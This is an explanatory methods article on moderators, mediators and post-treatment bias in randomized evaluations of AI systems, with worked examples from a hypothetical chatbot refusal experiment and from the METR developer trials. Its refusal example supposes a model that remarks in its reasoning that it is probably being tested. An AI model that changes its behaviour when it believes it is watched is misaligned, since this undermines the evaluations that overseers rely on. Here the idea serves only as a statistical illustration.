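# Pre-treatment moderators and post-treatment variables in randomized evaluations of AI systems

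## The roles a variable can play in a randomized experiment

A randomized experiment measures the effect of a treatment by assigning it at random and comparing outcomes. Researchers now use this design to study AI systems in two settings. In trials with people, some participants work with an AI tool and others work without it. In experiments on models, researchers change a model's instructions, internal states or training data and observe how its behaviour changes. The treatment is whatever the experimenter assigns, and an arm is the group that gets one version of it. A unit is the person, task, prompt, trained model or run (one sampled response from a model) assigned to an arm.

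The first result of a randomized experiment is an average effect, but analysts usually also want to know whether novices gain more than experts, or whether a safety instruction works on some requests and fails on others. To find out, they split the data by a variable and compare the arms within each part. This is sound if the treatment could not have changed the variable. Otherwise, the arms within each part no longer contain comparable units, and the comparison can show sizeable effects where there are none. This mistake is easy to make with AI systems because much of the data is produced after treatment begins, including hours of use, chat logs, reasoning traces, and activations (the internal numerical states a neural network computes while processing text).

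### Potential outcomes in a refusal experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer tests whether telling a chatbot that outside reviewers may read the conversation changes how often it refuses requests. The developer adds this notice to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The developer then runs the same 200 user prompts with the old system prompt (the control arm) and the new one (the treatment arm), and counts refusals in each.

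Write Y(1) for the outcome a unit would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome it would have without it. Here each is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of that difference over all units:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Each unit is assigned to one arm, so we observe only one of its two potential outcomes. Random assignment still lets us estimate the average effect. It makes the arm statistically independent of the pair (Y(1), Y(0)), so the average outcome in the control arm equals, in expectation, the average the treated units would have had without the treatment. The difference between the two arms' refusal rates is therefore an unbiased estimate of the ATE. The developer doesn't need to know or measure what makes some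 prompts draw more refusals than others.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for large language models generally. The context X might be a user's prompt, the treatment A a prompt template, and the outcome Y a safety metric, with Y(a) for the outcome under treatment a. Most of the paper concerns non-randomized logged data. In its routing example, a system sends harder queries to a larger model, which can then look worse in the logs because it answered harder questions. Random assignment removes that problem for comparisons of whole arms, but not for comparisons of groups that an analyst picks out afterwards.

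Randomizing model runs is a little different from randomizing patients. The experimenter decides which system prompt a run gets, so there is no self-selection into arms, and the treatment in one arm can't influence runs in the other. The experimenter can also use the same prompts in both arms, so that the arms contain identical requests. This doesn't reveal both potential outcomes of a single run, because each response is sampled separately, but repeated runs let the experimenter estimate each prompt's refusal rate under both system prompts. The order of the runs still needs to be randomized. If all the control runs are done on Monday and all the treatment runs on Tuesday, an unannounced model update in between would look like an effect of the system prompt.

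Runs of one prompt are not independent of each other, though. They share the wording and the topic, and a model that refuses a request for a bomb recipe once will probably refuse it ten times. Ten runs of each of 200 prompts make 2,000 runs in an arm, but they carry much less information than 2,000 different prompts would. With n prompts and m runs of each in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect is

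V/n + W/(nm)

where V is the variance of the true effect from prompt to prompt and W is the sampling noise within a prompt, added up over the two arms. More runs per prompt shrink the term with W and leave V/n where it was. Only more prompts reduce V/n. (If the developer cares about these 200 prompts and no others, V/n drops out.) An analysis that treats all 2,000 runs as separate units will therefore usually report too much certainty about prompts in general.

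### Moderators, mediators and manipulation checks

The vocabulary for further variables comes largely from psychology. Baron and Kenny (1986) wrote *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* because their colleagues were using "moderator" and "mediator" interchangeably, in one case for the same variable within a paragraph. They define a moderator as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between a predictor and an outcome, and a mediator as a variable that accounts for that relation. Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues applied the distinction to trials of psychiatric treatments in *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, where moderators identify on whom and under what circumstances treatments have different effects, and mediators identify why and how treatments have effects.

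For randomized experiments the definitions need to be a bit stricter than Baron and Kenny's, and four roles cover most of what an analyst will meet:

- A moderator is a pre-treatment variable across whose values the size of the treatment effect differs. Pre-treatment means that the treatment cannot have changed it.
- A mediator is a post-treatment variable (one the treatment could have changed) through which some of the effect on the outcome passes.
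- A manipulation check is a measurement of whether the treatment changed the thing it was meant to change.
- The outcome is the post-treatment variable whose change the experiment was run to measure.

Suppose half of the 200 prompts are plainly harmful and half are ambiguous, such as a question about medication doses that could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. If the new system prompt left refusals of the plainly harmful prompts at 90% but raised refusals of the ambiguous ones from 30% to 50%, prompt type would be a moderator, because the effect would be zero for one type and 20 percentage points for the other. If the rates stayed at 90% and 30% in both arms, prompt type would still strongly predict refusal, but it would not be a moderator, because the effect would be zero for both types.

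This is stricter than the 1986 paper because it requires a moderator to be pre-treatment. Baron and Kenny put moderator and predictor on the same causal level, both antecedent to the outcome, but they call it only "desirable" that the two be uncorrelated, because the interaction is then easier to interpret. That is too weak, since a variable that the treatment has shifted is correlated with the treatment, and splitting the data by it undermines the whole comparison as well as making a coefficient hard to interpret.

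The same measurement can also play different roles in different experiments. Baron and Kenny's example is perceived control, a participant's sense of being able to do something about a stressor such as noise or crowding. If the experimenter manipulates control to see whether having it reduces the stressor's harm, a question about perceived control is a manipulation check. If the theory is that the stressor does harm by taking away people's sense of control, the same question measures the mediator, and the researcher needs to measure it much better because the theory depends on it.

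The refusal experiment offers a similar case if the model sometimes remarks in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. If the developer added the line about reviewers to make the model suspect a test, the frequency of the remark is a manipulation check. If the developer thinks the line changes refusals by raising this suspicion, the remark is a candidate mediator, but showing that it is a mediator requires further assumptions. A researcher studying what makes models talk about tests would treat the remark as the outcome. It cannot be a moderator of the system prompt's effect in any of these designs, because the model writes it after reading the system prompt.

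### Could the treatment have changed it?

A variable is pre-treatment if the treatment could not have changed its value. People often check instead whether the experimenter recorded the variable before assigning the arms. This is a good habit, but it misclassifies some pre-treatment variables as post-treatment and some post-treatment variables as pre-treatment.

Suppose a rater labels each of the 200 prompts "plainly harmful" or "ambiguous" a month after the last run. If the rater reads only the prompts, the label is still pre-treatment, because changing the system prompt could not have altered their text. If the rater also sees the model's responses, the label is post-treatment, because a refusal may make a borderline request look worse than it is. A variable measured before anyone uses the AI tool can also be post-treatment. Participants in a trial might fill in a questionnaire about their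 motivation before they first open the tool but after hearing which arm they are in, and those who have just learned that they won't get the tool may well report less motivation.

A variable's role also depends on which treatment the experimenter is studying. Frauen and colleagues include retrieved documents, the texts that some systems look up before answering, in the context X of their general framework, but they treat retrieved evidence as an intermediate variable when they discuss systems that choose how to retrieve. Both classifications are correct. If the treatment is a new prompt template and the system retrieves its documents before applying the template, the documents are pre-treatment, and an analyst can ask whether the template helps more when they are long. If the treatment is a new retrieval method, the documents are post-treatment because the method changes which ones the system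 retrieves.

A variable that the treatment could have changed counts as post-treatment even if the data show no sign that it did. The reason is easier to see with numbers.

### A null effect that looks like moderation

The developer runs each of the 200 prompts once in each arm. The model refuses 90% of the plainly harmful prompts and 30% of the ambiguous ones, and the new system prompt changes neither rate. The model therefore refuses 120 of the 200 prompts, or 60%, in each arm.

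The new system prompt changes how often the model remarks on being tested. The remark appears in 80 of the plainly harmful runs in the control arm and 90 in the treatment arm. It appears in 20 of the ambiguous runs in the control arm and 80 in the treatment arm. Within each type of prompt, runs with and without the remark have the same refusal rate.

| Runs | Control: refused / total | Treatment: refused / total |
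|---|---|---|
| With remark, plainly harmful | 72 / 80 | 81 / 90 |
| With remark, ambiguous | 6 / 20 | 24 / 80 |
| **All with remark** | **78 / 100 (78%)** | **105 / 170 (61.8%)** |
| Without remark, plainly harmful | 18 / 20 | 9 / 10 |
| Without remark, ambiguous | 24 / 80 | 6 / 20 |
| **All without remark** | **42 / 100 (42%)** | **15 / 30 (50%)** |
| **All runs** | **120 / 200 (60%)** | **120 / 200 (60%)** |

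The new system prompt did not change the probability of refusal for any prompt in the table. But an analyst who splits the runs by the remark would conclude that it lowers refusals by 16 points when the model suspects a test and raises them by 8 points when it doesn't, and that these opposite effects cancel out to give the overall null result. A conventional test that treats the runs as independent would support this false conclusion, since the two gaps differ by 24 points with a standard error of about 12.

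The new system prompt changes which runs have the remark. In the control arm, 80% of the runs with the remark are responses to plainly harmful prompts. The new system prompt adds the remark to many responses to ambiguous prompts, so the plainly harmful share of this group falls to 53%, and its refusal rate falls too. Because most of the ambiguous prompts have left the group without the remark, the plainly harmful share there rises from 20% to 33%, which raises the refusal rate. The analyst is therefore comparing different mixtures of prompts and mistaking the difference between them for an effect.

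In 2018 Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, gave the general formula. Let T be the treatment, x the post-treatment variable, u some other cause of the outcome, γ the effect of u on the outcome and τ the true treatment effect. In the simplest case, where these effects are the same for every unit, the difference between the arms within one value of x is

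τ + γ × [E(u | T=1, x) − E(u | T=0, x)]

The term in brackets is the imbalance in u that the split creates. In the refusal example, τ is zero, u is whether the prompt is plainly harmful, and γ is the 60-point gap between the two types of prompt. The formula gives the spurious effects in the table: 60 × (0.529 − 0.80) = −16.2 points for runs with the remark, and 60 × (0.333 − 0.20) = +8 points for runs without it.

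Their example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose the researchers look only at students whose political interest is low after the class. The treated students in that group stayed uninterested despite taking the class, and they will tend to come from the lowest socioeconomic backgrounds, where people vote least anyway. The untreated students in the group include many whose interest the class would have raised. So the class can seem to reduce turnout even if it doesn't. Causal theorists call political interest here, and the remark in the refusal example, colliders, because both the treatment and some other cause of the outcome affect them. Holding a collider fixed creates a link that randomization had ruled out between the treatment and that other cause.

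Controlling for the variable in a regression does not remove the bias. Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias is a weighted combination of the biases within the subsets. In the refusal example, weighting the two gaps by the overall shares of runs with and without the remark gives an estimated system prompt effect of about −8 points, when the true effect is zero. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. The bias can take either sign and any size, depending on quantities that the analyst usually can't observe.

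Controlling for the type of prompt as well would fix the problem in this example, because prompt type is the only shared cause of the remark and the refusal, and it is in the data. Real prompts differ in wording, topic, language and many other features that affect both. The analyst would have to measure all of these features, which randomization was supposed to make unnecessary.

A balance test can't show that a variable is pre-treatment either. Analysts sometimes treat x as pre-treatment because its average doesn't differ significantly between the two arms. But failing to detect an effect isn't evidence that there is none, as Montgomery and colleagues point out, and even an average effect of exactly zero wouldn't be enough, because the treatment could move different units in different directions. Suppose that in the refusal example the new system prompt produced the remark in 50 plainly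 harmful runs and 50 ambiguous ones, instead of 90 and 80. The remark would then be perfectly balanced, appearing in 100 of 200 runs in each arm. Yet refusals would go from 78% to 60% among runs with the remark and from 42% to 60% among runs without it, giving spurious effects of −18 and +18 points. To treat the remark as pre-treatment, the developer would have to know that the system prompt didn't change it in any run. Comparing averages can't establish that, which is why the test for a pre-treatment variable is whether the treatment could have affected it.

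The developer's data do support some conclusions. The new system prompt raises the frequency of the remark from 50% to 85%, which is an ordinary causal estimate because the remark is here an outcome of a randomized treatment. The developer can also split the runs by type of prompt, which is pre-treatment, and will correctly find no effect on refusals in either half. The data also show that the model in the treatment arm refused 61.8% of the time when it made the remark. This figure correctly describes that arm, but the difference between it and the corresponding figure for the control arm is not a causal effect.

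### Adjustment outside experiments, and errors inside them

Statisticians have long known about the problem. The classic reference, Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable…* (1984), is less absolute than the advice people now draw from this literature, because it also covers observational studies, which lack random assignment. Rosenbaum argues that no single approach suits every observational study. Adjusting only for pre-treatment variables can leave bias, and so can adjusting for both pre- and post-treatment variables, though for different reasons.

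He names two circumstances in which adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable. One is when it plausibly stands in for an important pre-treatment variable that nobody measured. Test scores from the second year of high school, for example, might stand in for missing scores from before high school. The other is when the treated and control groups still differ a lot, after the usual adjustments, on a post-treatment variable that the treatment shouldn't have affected much. In his example, a large gap in hormone use suggests that the groups differed from the start. In both cases the analyst will typically have to check how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

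Neither argument carries over well to a randomized experiment. Random assignment balances the unmeasured pre-treatment variables in expectation, so a stand-in for them has little to correct. If two randomized arms differ a lot on a variable that the experimenter didn't expect the treatment to affect, the most likely explanations are chance, a fault in the assignment, or an unforeseen effect. An unforeseen effect is a finding to report, and adjusting for the variable would hide it. Rosenbaum's exceptions do matter for developers who work from logs, as in the routing example.

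Experimenters often condition on post-treatment variables despite the risk of bias. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed the 75 articles with experiments that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 of them (46.7%) did so. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped cases or subset the data because of one, and 8 did both. The review counted any variable that the treatment could plausibly have affected, so these 35 articles were at risk of bias but did not necessarily reach wrong conclusions. The evidence is stronger for 9 of the 75 articles, which conditioned on a variable that their own analyses showed the treatment had changed.

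To show how large the distortion can be, the same researchers ran their own experiment in April 2017. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For the treatment group, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. Most of the sample leaned Democratic, and the added sentence lowered support by 0.214 points (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.301).

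After the treatment, participants also placed Eid on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The authors computed each participant's ideological distance from her and then did on purpose what a reviewer might have asked for:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| All participants | −0.214 |
| Controlling for ideological distance | −0.057 (not significant) |
| Only participants within one point of Eid | +0.257 |
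| Only participants further away | −0.460 |

Taken at face value, the two subset results show that the endorsement helps Eid among people who feel close to her and hurts her among everyone else, which would be moderation with a reversal of sign. This pattern is plausible for partisan voters, which makes the problem with it easy to miss. The endorsement also made Eid seem more conservative, moving her average placement from 3.8 to 4.8. As a result, participants who felt close to her were usually centrists in the control group and somewhat conservative in the treatment group, with average self-placements of 3.7 and 4.6. Participants had reported their own ideology before the treatment, so it was balanced across the two groups until the sample was split by distance. Distance is a post-treatment variable because it depends partly on where participants placed Eid after the treatment. The same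 is true of any score or ratio built partly from post-treatment data.

Their reanalysis of published work gave more mixed results. Dickson, Gordon and Huber had run a laboratory game in which citizens could help or hinder an authority that punished people for not contributing to a common pot. The experimenters varied whether the authority earned a salary or kept the penalties, and how much the citizens could see. The original analysis dropped groups in which the authority had punished a contributor and controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds, both of which are post-treatment variables. When Montgomery and colleagues restored the dropped groups and removed the controls, they still found the main result, a clear negative effect of letting the authority keep the penalties when citizens had full information (−1.06, compared with −0.79 in the original analysis). The effect of limited information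 under a salary shrank from −0.72 to −0.58 and was no longer significant.

They attribute the fragile results to post-treatment bias. That may be right, but the numbers alone are weak evidence for it, since the shift from −0.72 to −0.58 is less than half a standard error and the original paper had already noted that some of its results depended on the specification. The design provides a better argument against the original analysis, because the treatments changed the behaviour that decided which groups stayed in the sample. The estimates from that sample therefore don't correspond to the effect on any group one could define in advance.

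Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring possible moderators before assigning the treatment. They concede that asking people about their politics first may affect their later answers. The equivalent with a model would be to ask it, before the request, whether it thinks it is being tested, which would introduce the idea in both arms. But with a model, unlike with people, the developer can instead run each prompt a number of times with the old system prompt, separately from the experiment, and record how often it draws the remark. That rate is a property of the prompt that the new system prompt cannot have changed, so the developer can use it as a moderator.

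## The METR developer trials: what may count as a moderator

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The researchers looked for moderators among many variables, some recorded before assignment and others dependent on what happened afterwards. In a second trial, which METR reported in February 2026, many developers tried to avoid working without AI. Some kept tasks out of the trial, and some abandoned tasks after learning which arm the tasks were in. These two kinds of selection affect the estimate differently.

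### Assigning tasks instead of developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and similar jobs, ideally of two hours or less. For every task the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. (METR used a different random scheme for 25 early tasks. Leaving them out hardly changes the result.)

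The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed. On AI-allowed tasks they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The unit of randomization is the task, so every developer works in both arms and the comparison isn't between different groups of people. Fixing the task list before randomization also keeps the outcome comparable. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it can write wordier code or lead people to split one change into two.

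Developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

### Controlling for the forecast

The 19% comes from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the others, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affects the time. The percentage change due to AI is exp(β) − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. (Strictly, exp(β) is a ratio of geometric means. It equals the ratio of average times if ε has the same distribution in both arms.)

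The difference between the two arms' average log times equals

β + δ × (average log F in the AI-allowed arm − average log F in the AI-disallowed arm) + noise

The term in brackets would average zero over many repetitions of the trial because tasks are assigned by coin flip, but it is almost never exactly zero in a single trial. In this trial, the AI-allowed tasks were a bit bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks, a difference well within chance (p = 0.28). The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages. If actual time grows in proportion to the forecast, dividing 1.34 by 116/106 leaves about 22%, so most of the gap between 34% and 19% comes from this imbalance. The rest presumably comes from the logarithm, which gives a few very long tasks less weight.

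Subtracting the imbalance in forecasts is safe because the developers made the forecasts before randomization, so any difference between the arms is due to chance rather than AI. The trial also collected another measure of difficulty, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much effort each task had required, which METR's regression leaves out. That rating was made after the work, so AI may well have changed it. Controlling for it would then remove part of the treatment effect along with the chance imbalance, and create the kind of bias that Montgomery and colleagues described.

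Controlling for the forecast also makes the estimate more precise. The correlation between the no-AI forecasts and the actual times was 0.59. A covariate with correlation ρ leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance unexplained, here about 65%, so controlling for the forecast improves precision roughly as much as running 50% more tasks. This is only approximate, because the correlation was calculated in minutes and the regression uses logarithms.

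Statisticians have argued about whether such adjustment is legitimate when the regression model is wrong, as it nearly always is. David Freedman showed in 2008 that it can make estimates less precise and introduces a bias in small samples. Lin (2012), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, answered that both problems are minor or easy to fix in large enough samples. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error. Adjustment can reduce precision when the arms differ in size and the regression fits a single slope to both. In a simulation Lin designed to be difficult for regression, with three-quarters of the subjects in one arm, ordinary adjustment nearly doubled the standard deviation of the estimate, from 0.093 to 0.171. Fitting a separate slope for each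 arm reduced it to 0.080. With equal arms, ordinary adjustment slightly improved precision.

METR's regression has one slope for both arms, which can reduce precision when the arms differ in size. The loss is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of units in one arm. Since 55% of the tasks were AI-allowed, that factor is about 0.01. Lin's remaining worry is specification search, in which researchers try several sets of covariates and report the one with the most favorable result. He agrees with Freedman that researchers should present the raw averages first. Becker and colleagues report the raw difference, along with several alternative regressions that all show a slowdown. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) extends Lin's approach to methods that don't assume a straight line, but the covariates still have to be pre-treatment.

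### Adding an interaction

To ask whether the effect differs between two kinds of task or developer, METR adds a characteristic X, coded 0 or 1, and its product with the treatment:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

The effect of AI is exp(β₁) − 1 where X is 0 and exp(β₁ + β₃) − 1 where X is 1. The coefficient β₂ captures any difference in time between the two subgroups without AI, which is not moderation. Only β₃ measures moderation, so the test for moderation is whether β₃ differs from zero. Finding a statistically significant effect in only one subgroup, a common shortcut, does not establish moderation, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, particularly when one subgroup is smaller.

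The logarithm also means that effects are compared as percentages. If AI adds 20% to the time every task takes, β₃ is zero and task length is not a moderator. In minutes, however, AI adds 6 to a half-hour task and 24 to a two-hour task, so task length is a moderator. Both scales are valid, so any claim of moderation has to specify which one it uses.

### Which of the subgroup variables are pre-treatment

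METR ran this model, or a similar subset analysis, on about a dozen variables. The main ones differ in when they took their values:

| Variable | When it took its value | Could assignment have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the type of task | Rated when the developer listed the task | No |
| Need for documentation and other references | Rated when the developer listed the task | No |
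| Forecast speedup from AI | Forecast when the developer listed the task | No |
| Cursor experience before the trial | Before the trial, but reported in an exit survey | Not the experience, possibly the report |
| Cursor hours, including hours in the trial | Grows during the trial | Yes |
| Style of AI use | Reported after the trial | Yes |
| Scope creep on AI-allowed tasks | Reported after the trial | Yes |
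| Unfinished tasks | After assignment | Yes |

Developers' familiarity with a task is a legitimate moderator. They rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and METR counted ratings above 3 as high. AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew well. METR chose the cutoff to split the tasks into two groups of similar size, which is harmless because the choice depended only on the ratings. The main weakness is that METR collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks.

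The ratings of reference needs come from the same form, but the published account of them is inconsistent. On the form, 1 meant that the developer would need extensive documentation and 3 that they could do the task entirely from memory. Becker and colleagues reverse this scale when they describe ratings of 1 and 2 as low needs and 3 as high needs. They report a larger slowdown where developers needed fewer outside resources. That result stands if the mistake is only in the description, but the true result is the opposite if the analysis used the same labels. The first possibility fits better with the familiarity result, since people who can work from memory usually know the task well, but only checking the data, which METR has published, would show which is correct.

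The forecast speedup is also pre-treatment. Developers made the forecasts without knowing which arm a task would be in, so the errors in them affect both arms alike. They were too optimistic about the average effect, but the slowdown shrank as the forecast speedup grew, and it disappeared in the top third of tasks, where they had predicted that AI would save at least 33% of the time. So they had some idea of where AI would help more.

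Seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before the trial, and they slowed down about as much as the rest. This earlier experience is a pre-treatment variable, but METR asked about the hours of use in an exit survey, after the developers had spent weeks with the tool. Someone who found Cursor frustrating might remember having used it less before the trial. Asking the same question at the first call would have avoided this.

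### The 50-hour bucket

METR also grouped tasks by the developer's total Cursor experience when doing the task, which included hours from before the trial and hours spent on AI-allowed tasks during it. Including the trial hours turns a pre-treatment variable into a post-treatment one in two ways. First, the time spent on AI-allowed tasks is the outcome measured for those tasks, so a developer whom AI slows down will reach 30 hours sooner than one whom it speeds up. Second, METR assigned tasks in batches, and developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI. A developer who saved the AI-allowed tasks for last would have more accumulated hours when doing them than when doing the AI-disallowed tasks, so the experience groups could contain different kinds of task in the two arms.

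The estimates showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, then a speedup of about 25% beyond 50. This doesn't establish that developers need 50 hours to learn the tool, because the group above 50 hours contained a single developer and the result could reflect anything about that person or project. After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR of a mistake in the exit survey and said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and moving their tasks into the group above 50 hours changes its estimate from a speedup of about 25% to about 0%. METR reports the correction in a footnote but left the original figure in place to keep its method consistent between developers.

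A related check has a similar flaw. To see whether beginners' mistakes caused the slowdown, METR excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks that each developer completed, and the slowdown stayed about the same. But this removes early tasks from only one arm, so if developers tend to start with easy tasks or get tired as the weeks go on, the remaining AI-allowed tasks are no longer comparable with the AI-disallowed ones. A fairer version would fix the order of the tasks before randomization and drop the first few from both arms.

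### Answers from the exit survey

After the trial, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Those who experimented or used it as much as possible had a somewhat larger slowdown, though Becker and colleagues see no clear pattern. METR also asked about scope creep, meaning that developers did more on a task because they had AI. Those who reported it had a smaller slowdown, which the researchers take as evidence against scope creep as a cause of the slowdown.

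These answers introduce less bias than the remark about being tested did in the refusal experiment, because all of a developer's tasks, with and without AI, land in the same subgroup, so the two arms still contain the same people. But the answer can depend on how the tasks went. Suppose AI makes no difference to a developer's speed, but two tasks with hidden bugs happen to fall in the AI-allowed arm. Looking back on those long days, the developer may well say "I was experimenting". The group of experimenters will then contain more people whose AI-allowed tasks happened to take longer, and the results for that group will show a slowdown that AI did not cause.

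With scope creep, it is also unclear which came first. Developers may have added extras because AI was saving them time. In that case, a small slowdown led to scope creep, and the subgroup result is little evidence of whether larger tasks explain the average effect. The answers are still useful as descriptions of how people worked. To find a moderator, METR could have asked developers before the trial how they normally use AI. The amount of work on each task is better treated as a second outcome. METR did compare it and found that developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

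### Subsetting by unfinished tasks

Developers had promised to finish all their tasks, but three of them left 7 AI-disallowed tasks undone and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks undone. METR repeated the analysis on subsets of developers to check whether this affected the result. The slowdown was 42% among developers who had finished all their AI-disallowed tasks, 21% among those who had finished all their AI-allowed tasks, and 21% among those who had finished everything.

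Becker and colleagues find this reassuring because a slowdown appears each time. But whether people finish can depend on the arms they were assigned, so METR couldn't have identified these subsets in advance. The 42% comes from leaving out three people. It reflects how much an average over 16 developers depends on a few of them, and doesn't mean that AI slows conscientious developers more.

The number of missing tasks is more informative. About 6% of tasks in the AI-disallowed arm went missing in this way, compared with about 4% in the AI-allowed arm. These tasks would have to be very unusual to produce a 19% slowdown on their own, which an analyst can check by placing bounds on the missing times. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard, and the effect of these is harder to judge. The developers said the assigned arm did not influence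 their decisions, and METR's own review reached the same conclusion. Still, AI can affect which tasks turn out to be too hard, so ideally the trial would record the time spent on a task before the developer gave up.

### How much 246 tasks can show about subgroups

Testing even a legitimate moderator takes a lot of data. The interval from 2% to 39% implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. If the tasks are split into two equal halves, the standard error for each half is √2 times as large, and the standard error of the difference between them is twice the original, about 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.44. That corresponds to a 48% slowdown in one half and a 5% speedup in the other.

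Estimates for familiarity and reference needs are less precise, because METR has ratings for only half the tasks. The comparison by Cursor experience is effectively between seven developers and nine, so more tasks from the same people would not help much. The finding that experienced Cursor users slowed down about as much as the others is therefore weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

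Testing many variables also raises the risk of false positives. If none of a dozen independent variables moderates the effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 46%. METR says that it lacks the power for multiple comparisons and that its analysis of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown is speculative. Results that happen to fit a good story call for particular caution. A new trial could name one or two moderators in advance and report β₃ with its interval for each.

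### Moderation without causation

If a larger trial confirmed the familiarity result, a manager could use it to decide where to discourage AI, because AI would on average do worse on familiar tasks. The result would not show that moving developers to unfamiliar code would make AI more useful to them.

Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, separates these two claims. Treatment effect heterogeneity means that the effect differs between groups as they exist. Causal moderation means that changing the moderator would change the effect. If Y(t, s) is the outcome when the treatment has value t and the moderator has value s, the average causal moderation is

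E[{Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)} − {Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)}]

The causal effect of a moderator is the difference between the treatment's effects on the same units under two values of the moderator, whereas a subgroup analysis compares different units. Random assignment of AI identifies its effect within familiar tasks and within unfamiliar tasks, but because familiarity was not randomized, it does not identify whether familiarity causes any difference between the two effects.

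Suppose that AI adds 30% to the time tasks take in huge codebases and nothing in small ones, regardless of how familiar the developer is with the task. If 80% of the familiar tasks are in huge codebases but only 30% of the unfamiliar ones are, and all tasks would take equally long without AI, the slowdown will be 24% for familiar tasks and 9% for unfamiliar ones. Familiarity is then a moderator and useful for predicting the slowdown, even though changing a developer's familiarity with a task would not change how much AI slows it down.

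Epidemiologists often call the first claim "effect modification" and the second "interaction". *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the difference with childhood nutrition, adult nutrition and diabetes. Effect modification is present if the effect of better adult nutrition differs between people who were well fed as children and people who weren't. Interaction is present if also intervening on childhood nutrition would change the effect of better adult nutrition. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* illustrates effect modification with the question of whether religious attendance affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently, which doesn't require imagining a change of birthplace. In METR's interaction model, "interaction" refers only to the product of two variables, and the model estimates effect modification.

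Becker and colleagues go further and list familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown, and suggest that their developers' long experience explains why they didn't find the speedups that earlier trials did. This claim of causal moderation may be true, and several developers said that AI helped most with things they hadn't done before. But the earlier trials also used smaller, artificial tasks and different tools, which could explain the different results.

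Bansak's method for estimating causal moderation requires assumptions that go beyond the experiment. The treatment must not affect the moderator or the control variables. Among units with the same values of the controls, the moderator must be as good as random, and both of its values must occur. The analyst estimates the moderator's effect on the outcome separately in each arm, as in an observational study, and subtracts one estimate from the other. For METR, this would mean comparing familiar with unfamiliar tasks within each arm, controlling for developer, forecast length and type of task, and then taking the difference between the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed estimates. METR's interaction model is not enough, because it includes an interaction with AI only for the characteristic being studied. A better experiment would randomize familiarity too, for instance by randomly assigning each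 task to the maintainer who knows that part of the code or to a colleague who doesn't, and then randomizing whether AI is allowed.

### The second trial

METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025. The following February, METR (2026) published an update with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), and both intervals include zero.

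Earlier participation is a pre-treatment variable, so an analyst can ask whether it moderates the effect. The published intervals imply a difference between returning and new developers of about one standard error, which is no evidence of moderation. The change since the first trial, from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup, is larger, at about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. But this change is not a clean measure of progress in AI, because the year was not randomized. The tools improved between the trials, but six developers also did not return, pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers became choosier about their tasks.

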